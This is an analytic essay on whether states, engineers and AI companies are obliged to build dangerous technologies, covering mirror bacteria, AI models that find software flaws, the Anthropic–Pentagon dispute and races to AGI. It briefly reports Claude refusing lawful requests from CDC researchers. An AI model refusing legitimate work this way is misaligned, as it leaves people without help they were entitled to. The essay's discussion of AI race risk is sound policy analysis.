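Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life on earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, and nobody has made one. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise ordinary germs partly by the shape of their molecules, and that few natural predators could eat it. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria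 unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real.

The 2026 US policy added mirror organisms to the research the government will not fund. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) called this excellent in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and said it was in line with what many signatories of the *Science* article wanted. Other scientists disagree about imposing a ban at this stage. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against the research.

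The usual reasons for building a dangerous technology before a rival does apply poorly to mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium would make a poor deterrent because it could spread back to whoever released it, and a rival who didn't care about that would not be deterred by another country's bacterium. Building one first would not stop others from following, and it would show them that it was possible. It would also create the danger at once, while the scientists who issued the warning thought a working organism was at least a decade away.

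The remaining reason to make a mirror organism is to learn how to protect against it. Researchers can already study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce by themselves, and plan how to detect an outbreak. A whole organism might teach them more. But even a good drug for people would do little for forests, crops and wild animals, so the extra knowledge would protect only part of what the experiment put at risk. If a rival did make a mirror organism, a government would have a better reason to want a sample. It would still need to weigh a few months' head start on a treatment against creating another place from which the organism could escape.

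Mirror life also differs from the atomic bomb in how many people want it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg compares past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when its equipment is large and visible, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand. Few people want mirror life today, but it may become easier to hide if biology keeps getting cheaper. A ban is therefore more promising now than it would be after several laboratories had started.

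### Building the protection first

Sandberg discusses differential technology development, a strategy he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that the protection arrives first. Sandberg notes that nothing in science required ocean travel to come before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

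He divides protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as coded locks did for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the damage it does without changing it, as seat belts do in cars. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does compared with coal. Timing also matters within a single project, as the locks show. American forces resented them and were slow to install them, and the codes may have been all zeros for years.

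Encryption is the clearest current example. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes that protect banks and private messages. Mathematicians are designing replacements that it should not be able to break, and they don't need such a computer because they can reason about what it could compute. A government that feared a rival's quantum computer would have a strong duty to change its codes, whether or not it built one of its own.

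Screening orders for synthetic DNA works in a similar way. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous requests and refuse them. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes an American standard, due to apply from 13 October 2026, that requires these companies to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had a plain duty to build something protective here, but it was late in fulfilling it, and the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the deadline.

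Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related idea, d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up work on tools that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. Differential development is mainly about the order in which technologies arrive, but Buterin also cares who controls them. He prefers protections, such as air filters in schools, that people can use without handing power to a government or a large company. That preference probably excludes a secret agency that watches every laboratory.

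Neither strategy settles what to do when an inventor misjudges a technology. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that reflect little radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used his work to design stealth aircraft. But Sandberg thinks some judgements are easier, especially when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. For example, it was clear before the first atomic bomb exploded that it would release far more energy than dynamite.

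### Software that finds its own flaws

Cyber security is a harder test because defenders and attackers often need the same skill, which is finding mistakes in a program that would let an intruder in. The defender then repairs the mistake, while the attacker exploits it. An AI system that is very good at finding such mistakes is therefore both dangerous and protective.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and maintainers of widely used software so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers fixed that flaw, but Anthropic said that more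 than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired when it announced the model.

That last figure suggests that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, and a hospital may run a scanner whose manufacturer stopped supporting it years ago. If a company gives defenders a much better way to find flaws but no help fixing them, the main result may be a list of unfixed flaws that the company has to keep secret.

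OpenAI took a similar approach to GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions for defenders through its Daybreak programme. It had placed Astra at "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies' measures differ, so that gap is only a rough guide to how long a lead lasts, but many organisations take much longer to replace old software.

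Restricting access gives defenders a head start that ends when a rival releases something comparable without the restrictions. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify, would end it most completely, because nobody could withdraw the copies. How much the head start helps depends on what defenders repair before then and on who counts as a defender. A large bank is likely to get access, while a small town's water company probably won't, although it would suffer from the same attack.

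Defenders do not always need the skills of an attacker. Programmers can write software in languages that rule out whole classes of mistake, or prove mathematically that a small critical program does what it should. Both methods remove flaws that nobody has found yet, much as Tucker's general-purpose drugs would work against germs that nobody has made. But both are slow and expensive, and most existing software will not benefit from them soon. For that software, a tool that finds flaws offers protection that is hard to get otherwise, which is a good reason to give defenders such a tool once it exists. Whether that protection also justified creating the tool depends partly on whether someone else would soon have created it anyway.

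### If attacking is cheaper

A defender has to protect every point because an attacker can choose the weakest one. An attacker who finds a city ready for one epidemic could start two, or could put a bomb on a ship to avoid a missile shield. People who expect advanced AI to make many such weapons cheap sometimes conclude that spreading defensive tools will not be enough, and that a few governments must keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

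The first part of this argument is sound for some hazards. If a single release could destroy most plant life, blocking 95% of attempts would still be a failure. But this is a reason to prevent anyone from making the technology, and a poor reason to make it oneself. A government that already has a monopoly on it might enforce a ban, but would then also be the most likely source of a leak or abuse.

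For lesser hazards, a defence can be worth buying even if it costs more than the attack. People fit locks even though a burglar can break a window with a stone. Suppose a defence costs a city ten times as much as the attack it prevents, and the attack would do damage worth a thousand times what it costs the attacker. The city should buy the defence whenever the chance of such an attack is above 1%. Attackers also have limited skill and patience, and many give up when the easiest methods stop working.

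### What decides the matter

The case for looking for weaknesses early, even by dangerous means, is stronger when they are easier to repair once found. A software company can send a repair around the world in an hour, although owners may take years to install it. Vaccinating people takes longer, and vaccinating a forest is impossible.

How quickly a technology can be copied determines how long a lead lasts and whether anyone can undo a leak. A thief can copy a computer file in seconds and a contagious germ copies itself, while a uranium enrichment plant takes years to reproduce. Fast copying also helps defenders if their fix is a file, but it helps them much less if they have to build a factory to counter an attack that is a file.

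But the most important question is whether anyone can make the countermeasure without the hazard.

| Hazard | Can people repair the weakness? | How fast can it be copied? | Can they make the protection without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum code-breaking | Yes, except for messages already stolen | Slowly | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps in people, hardly in nature | It could multiply by itself | Much of it |
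| Vaccine-resistant anthrax | Yes, with new drugs or vaccines | Quickly, from a stolen sample | Mostly, but testing a vaccine needs the strain |
| AI that finds software flaws | Yes, if owners install the repairs | In seconds, if the model leaks | Partly, with safer software |

Where the answer in the last column is yes, the duty to protect gives no reason to build the hazard, even if the rival is frightening. Where the answer is only partly yes, the duty covers building only as much of the hazard as protection requires. For example, a company repairing a program has to know where the flaw is and may need to show that an intruder could use it, but it does not need a finished weapon that breaks into a million computers.

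## Do engineers and companies owe their country such work?

A government with a duty to build something dangerous still has to find people who can build it. In the 1940s the US government could gather physicists at Los Alamos and supervise its contractors closely. Many of the best AI engineers now work for private companies that also sell to banks and students. Some people think these engineers have a duty to help defend the country.

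### A debt to the country

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley's engineering elite has "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation". They think it has neglected this obligation in favour of shopping sites, photo-sharing apps and advertising. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs.

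Karp and Zamiska give two main arguments that engineers and companies owe their country such work. The first is that public money paid for much of the early research behind computers and the internet, so the companies that grew rich on it owe something to the country that made their success possible. The second is that America's adversaries will not pause to debate whether AI weapons are a good idea. Karp and Zamiska conclude that somebody will build these weapons, and they want the United States and its allies to start a new Manhattan Project to keep control of the most advanced ones.

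Karp and Zamiska's best-known example of neglect is Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract. Karp and Zamiska accept that citizens may argue about whether a war is right, but they think that if a marine asks for a better rifle, engineers should build it, and that the same applies to software.

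The debt may be real, but that does not settle how anyone should repay it. Farmers and shopkeepers also profit from the internet, and they repay the public through taxes, some of which pay for defence. The US armed forces pay the fees of some medical students in return for years of service, but those students know the terms before they accept the money, whereas Google's engineers accepted no such terms.

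The argument about adversaries is another version of "they might build it". Even if it showed that the state needed a particular weapon, it wouldn't show that a particular engineer must work on it. The example of the marine's rifle is persuasive because the marine is already in danger and needs the rifle now. A new kind of AI weapon that takes ten years to develop meets no such immediate need, so there is time to ask what it is for.

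Palantir would also profit if people accepted the argument. It took on work for Project Maven after Google left, and governments supplied more than half of its revenue in 2024. In 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. John Ganz, who reviewed the book for Bloomberg, suspected that it was really sales material. Palantir's financial interest doesn't make Karp and Zamiska wrong, but someone who isn't selling anything should check their claims about how urgent the threat is, as with the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles.

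### The engineer who arms nobody

Forge (2004), in *The Morality of weapons research*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He holds that engineers are responsible for the ways people can use the tools they design, including weapons. He also holds that no weapon is inherently defensive, so there is no such thing as "defensive" weapons research.

Engineers who design a weapon that seems defensive may be unable to ensure that it protects only people who are under attack. Anti-aircraft missiles can do little except shoot down aircraft, but in October 1973 Egypt used them to protect the troops who crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces in Sinai.

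If Forge is right, an engineer can't avoid responsibility by choosing projects labelled "defence". His claim is a weaker objection to developing countermeasures, because a vaccine or a repaired computer program might embolden its owner but isn't itself a means of harming anyone.

Forge concludes that engineers have a professional duty not to provide the means to harm. In 2004 he allowed exceptions if there was strong assurance that the results would be used only as a just means in a just cause. The word "only" makes this condition very demanding, and it became even harder to meet in 2009, when Forge argued that nobody can estimate a new weapon's harms in advance.

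Forge's later books allow almost no exceptions. According to the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who reviewed two of them, Forge came to hold that inventing, developing or improving weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. Excusing an act normally means accepting that it was wrong but blaming the person less for it, as when someone acts under a threat. Read strictly, the later view would deny an excuse even to a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb out of fear of Hitler.

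Leveringhaus contrasts Forge with Hegel, who thought that people invented gunpowder because they needed it. Hegel's remark would excuse far too much if every weapon that somebody wanted counted as needed, but it suggests a reply to Forge, because some people do need weapons that don't yet exist. Since 2022, for example, Ukrainian engineers have designed drones to stop an invading army. They can't be sure that nobody will ever copy the designs for a worse purpose, so they would fail even Forge's earlier test, yet it is hard to believe that they are doing wrong.

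The Ukrainian case supports a permission to build weapons more clearly than a duty to build them. A programmer in Kharkiv who drives an ambulance instead of designing drones has not obviously failed anyone. Anyone who argues that she has would need to explain how her state's duty became hers.

### How a public duty reaches a private person

A city's duty to put out fires obliges it to organise a fire brigade and obliges residents to pay their share, but it doesn't oblige each resident to become a firefighter. In the same way, a state's duty to build a weapon gives it a reason to arrange the work and gives citizens a reason to bear a fair part of the burden, which most of them can do without working on the weapon.

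Hobbes, who argued that rulers should have enormous power, took a similar view of soldiers. In *Leviathan* he says that a man ordered to fight may in many cases refuse without injustice, for instance if he supplies an adequate substitute. He also makes some allowance for timid people. But when the defence of the country needs everyone who can bear arms, he says they are all obliged to fight.

On this view, how much an engineer owes depends on how hard she is to replace. Suppose a necessary project needs 200 engineers and the country has 5,000 who could do the work. If 200 volunteer, the others have nothing to contribute except taxes. If only 150 volunteer, the other 4,850 share some responsibility for filling the remaining 50 places. If they drew lots, each would have about a one in a hundred chance of being chosen. If only one person in the country can solve a vital problem, she has a much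 stronger duty, though it would still be limited by what she would have to give up and whom the work would endanger.

A state rarely has to rely on such private duties, because it has other ways to get the work done.

- It can **contract** for the work. If too few engineers apply, it can offer better pay or conditions.
- It can **tax** people and pay for laboratories of its own. This takes longer, but it spreads the cost among everyone the weapon would protect.
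- It can **compel** people or companies. Many countries have conscripted soldiers, and the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to defence orders.

Compulsion can be fairer than an appeal to patriotism, even though it sounds harsher. Legislators who pass a conscription law have to define who must serve and for how long, and they answer to voters. The law can also require that conscripts be paid and allow them to challenge their conscription. When an official or another company's chief executive tells engineers that they have a duty, the conscientious ones may bear the whole burden, and nobody has to explain why.

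Conscience can excuse someone even from a legal duty. Many countries that conscript soldiers let objectors do civilian work instead. The US Supreme Court held in 1971 that American law exempts from the draft only people who oppose all war, not those who object to a particular one. One reason for such a rule is that officials would struggle to tell sincere objections to a particular war from convenient ones. The same difficulty arises with engineers who will work on radar but not on bombs, although it matters less while the state can hire someone else.

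A company is a harder case than a person because its directors and employees may disagree in conscience, and a principled refusal may also be good publicity. Unlike a government, a company is not elected and has no intelligence service to find out what a rival is building, so it has no standing to decide alone that the country needs a dangerous weapon or which wars the country should fight.

Refusing to take part in something doesn't by itself decide the matter for the state. A printer who won't print a minister's leaflets leaves the minister free to find another printer. But if the printer owns the only press in the country, his refusal comes close to a veto, and the state has a better case for compelling him.

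### The two uses Anthropic refused

The AI company Anthropic was already doing military work when it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system kills without human control.

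In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Since it was willing to help with almost everything else, the dispute was about whether a company that helps defend its country must let the state decide every use, not whether it must help at all.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. For example, AI could read millions of records that an agency could never have hired enough people to read. On weapons, he said Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. But he wrote on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in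 good conscience" agree to its demand.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. MeriTalk quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the defence department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of vital AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because that leaves commanders uncertain about what they can do.

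Thayer's concern is reasonable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want an officer to make that call with a missile in the air. But the two sides could have solved this by agreeing on exceptions beforehand, such as one for defences that must fire faster than a person can react.

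It is also unclear what the Pentagon lost by accepting the limits. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February, according to WFMD, that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the country lost little from the restrictions at the time. They would have mattered if the government had changed its policy or disagreed with Anthropic about what counted as surveillance or human involvement.

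The social contract supports the refusal about surveillance better than the refusal about weapons. The state's duty to build rests on its duty to protect its citizens, and mass surveillance exposes those same citizens to their government. The refusal about weapons rests on an engineering judgment. A manufacturer who knows that a bridge will hold only twenty tonnes should tell any buyer. But an army in desperate trouble might reasonably drive a heavier tank across, and the manufacturer is badly placed to judge how desperate the army is.

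### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei to accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. He never invoked the act, which left open whether it allows this.

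The California court pointed out that these threats conflict, since one implies that Anthropic is essential to national security and the other implies that it is a danger. If citizens' safety depended on Claude, the government would have had a reason to compel Anthropic to supply it, but excluding Anthropic took Claude away from the people it was supposed to protect. A belief that Anthropic owed the country its work therefore can't justify the designation, although a belief that its work was unreliable might.

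In the same meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. In Hobbes's terms, adequate soldiers were available to take Anthropic's place, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic failed in a duty to its country by declining two uses.

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, supported by a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and said he thought they were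 "very close".

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law** | Section 3252, on defence purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
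| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Result** | Struck down | Upheld by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, but barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling other companies to avoid it went far beyond ending a contract.

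The appeals court gave the government more latitude. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing to the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

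Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, a commander may reasonably want a tool that has never refused a lawful request, and a government does not need to prove that a supplier is disloyal before buying from another.

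Neither ruling decided whether Anthropic owed its country unrestricted use of Claude. Morally, the company can have a right to refuse, and the Pentagon can have a right to stop buying from it. Punishing the refusal as well creates a problem, because other companies will notice. A company can weigh the loss of one contract against its principles, but one that might lose most of its business by refusing is closer to being coerced, and an outsider could no longer tell whether it agreed because it thought the work was right.

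Engineers may also disagree with their employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon therefore did not mean that all its employees accepted the Pentagon's terms. An employee who objects can ask to move to another project or resign, as Rotblat did at Los Alamos. But she can object to a particular use only if she knows about it, and Anthropic itself could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

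### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

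For now, Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They may use it for other customers, and other federal agencies may use it too. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is much broader than the two restrictions Lin described, so the two sides may not agree about what Anthropic refused.

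A law forbidding both uses could have given each side most of what it said it wanted in February. Anthropic would not have needed its own restrictions, and the Pentagon would have lost only uses that Parnell said it did not want. Elected legislators would have set the limits, which would have applied to every supplier, including those that never objected.

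## Should a careful AI company build because a careless one will?

When Anthropic refused two military uses of Claude, the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that had not refused any. AI companies often justify building in the first place on similar grounds, saying that if they stopped, someone else would build the same systems, probably with less care. This replaceability argument holds that building is acceptable, or even required, because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would otherwise build the same thing. A state can also appeal to its duty to protect its citizens, but a company has no citizens, so its case depends much more on being better than whoever would replace it.

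### What the companies have claimed

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's main reason for building frontier systems was safety research rather than competition from rivals. It thought research on these systems was "necessary" because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would also need large models to prove it. Rivals matter indirectly to this case for countermeasure building, because they keep advancing the frontier and a cautious laboratory that fell far behind would be studying the wrong systems.

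"Necessary" suggests a duty, but it is unclear whose. Anthropic wrote that the research requires an institution that can work with large models and puts safety first. The need for such an institution, like the need for a fire brigade, doesn't oblige anyone in particular to found it. Anthropic also accepted limits. It acknowledged that safety research could speed up dangerous technology, and it held back the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It wrote that if safety proved unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and that it would act as if safety might be unsolvable until it had enough evidence otherwise. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the company had said nothing about its own incentives to accelerate, or about how its work would affect other laboratories.

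By February 2026, competition between developers had become central to the argument. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It therefore separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if the company could not be certain that its AI would be safe.

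Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. It would delay if it had a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, but only for as long as the lead lasted. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors could make a strong case that they had contained the risk and Anthropic couldn't yet match them. It made no promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the replaceability argument is about.

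OpenAI had adopted a narrower rule in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the rule drew criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, but in August Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company planned changes.

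OpenAI's clause allows the company to relax its safeguards but doesn't oblige it to, and it doesn't address whether to build. Its weakness is that a company can be more protective than a careless rival and still be much less protective than it was before. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards keep a risk at 2% and a rival releases a system with a risk of 10%. OpenAI could let its own risk rise to 8% and remain the more careful of the two. Only the condition about overall risk would stop it, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

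Anthropic's position is harder to classify because the company claims only a permission to continue, but its argument, if it worked, would support a stronger claim. If a lone pause would make the world less safe, that is a reason not to pause, and a strong enough reason of that kind would amount to a duty to continue. Anthropic has never claimed such a duty. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026), and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases where it had made no promise.

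### The job somebody else would take

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse behind these arguments. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that people must count their share of a harm even when the share is too small to notice. This applies to AI companies that each add a little to the risk of a disaster, as it did to the ten states that each made the others slightly less safe.

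Glover's bean example does not refute the excuse that someone else would do the same thing in one's place. Glover accepted that refusing may save nobody in such cases, but he thought people who use this excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as how their example encourages others.

The excuse that a careless company will build the technology anyway can't create a duty to build it. If a company's decision to build makes no difference, refusing is at least as acceptable. A company that claims a duty has to argue that its building makes things better, which is a much more ambitious claim and needs evidence about both the company and its rivals.

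In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes a case that raises the question of whether someone should do dangerous work because a less scrupulous person otherwise will. George is an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops them. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious.

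Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. On that view, people should give up their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make doing so useful. Williams still thought consequences mattered, and that Jim probably should shoot one prisoner to save the others. But the prisoners are in front of Jim and will certainly die if he refuses, while George would only slow some research by an unknown amount by taking the job.

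Williams's argument defends a person who refuses. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether it may build, since the founders of an AI laboratory are not being asked to give up a lifelong objection to AI. More importantly, George would fill a post that the other chemist would otherwise fill, so the number of weapons researchers would stay the same. An engineer who takes a job at an existing AI company is in George's position. But several of Anthropic's founders had earlier led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, which carried on after they left, so their new company added to the number of competitors.

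### When a careful entrant makes things safer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company is building a powerful AI system by itself and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company, which would have a 10% chance, is considering whether to enter. If it does, each company is equally likely to finish first, and only the winner's system matters. But competition will also make both companies hurry, which adds *x* percentage points to the risk of each. The total risk, as a percentage, is then the average of 20 + *x* and 10 + *x*, or 15 + *x*. Entry makes the world safer only if *x* is below 5.

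| The entrant | Total risk | Entry helps if |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 10% risk and wins half the time | 15 + *x* | *x* is below 5 |
| Has a 10% risk but wins only a quarter of the time | 17.5 + *x* | *x* is below 2.5 |
| Thinks its risk is 10%, but it is really 16% | 18 + *x* | *x* is below 2 |
| Is no more careful than its rival | 20 + *x* | Never |
| Has a 10% risk, and its research cuts the rival's by 4 points | 13 + *x* | *x* is below 7 |

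Anthropic relies on the last row when it points to its research and its influence on policy. That influence may be real, but it needs separate evidence, and a company could have some of it without entering the race. If an independent institute could cut the careless company's risk from 20% to 15% by publishing safety methods, a careful company with an *x* of 1, and so a total risk of 16%, would be the worse option. The condition of necessity applies to companies as well as to states.

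Even when a careful company lowers the total risk by entering, it may cause the disaster itself. With an *x* of 1, the total risk falls from 20% to 16%, but 5.5 of those 16 percentage points are the risk that the careful company causes the disaster. Someone who shares Williams's view could think that a company is permitted to accept this, but deny that any company is obliged to.

Staying may be better than leaving even if entering was a mistake. Suppose that *x* turns out to be 6, so that the careful company's entry raised the total risk from 20% to 21%. If the company now leaves, its rival may keep the habits and investors it acquired during the race and continue at 26%. The company would then be right that leaving would make things worse, but this wouldn't justify its decision to enter. The victim who leaves his Taser at home is in a similar position when he truthfully says that he has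 only a gun.

### How much does competition add?

Nobody has measured *x*, but there is some evidence that it is above zero. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

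The three economists also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation to UChicago Harris (2026) was that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This explains well why executives might warn about a technology while building it, but it is a poor justification for building it, because every company in the race, including the most careless, can use the same reasoning.

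The economists find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This conflicts with Anthropic's worry that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Both can be right only if rivals would not believe the company's commitment, or if they care so much about winning that it would hardly affect them. The economists also find that a cautious public project could reduce risk in some circumstances, so adding a competitor is not always harmful. But that project would be designed to put safety ahead of speed, and a company that has to attract investors will find it hard to promise that for long.

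The result about more companies assumes that the industry's total resources stay fixed. A real entrant usually brings new money, and in the model extra resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They make AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. An entrant would therefore need to know whether the industry has more or fewer companies than the critical number, which nobody knows.

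*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online were paired, and each was told to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payments from the rounds. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

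Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and data from 338 participants supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

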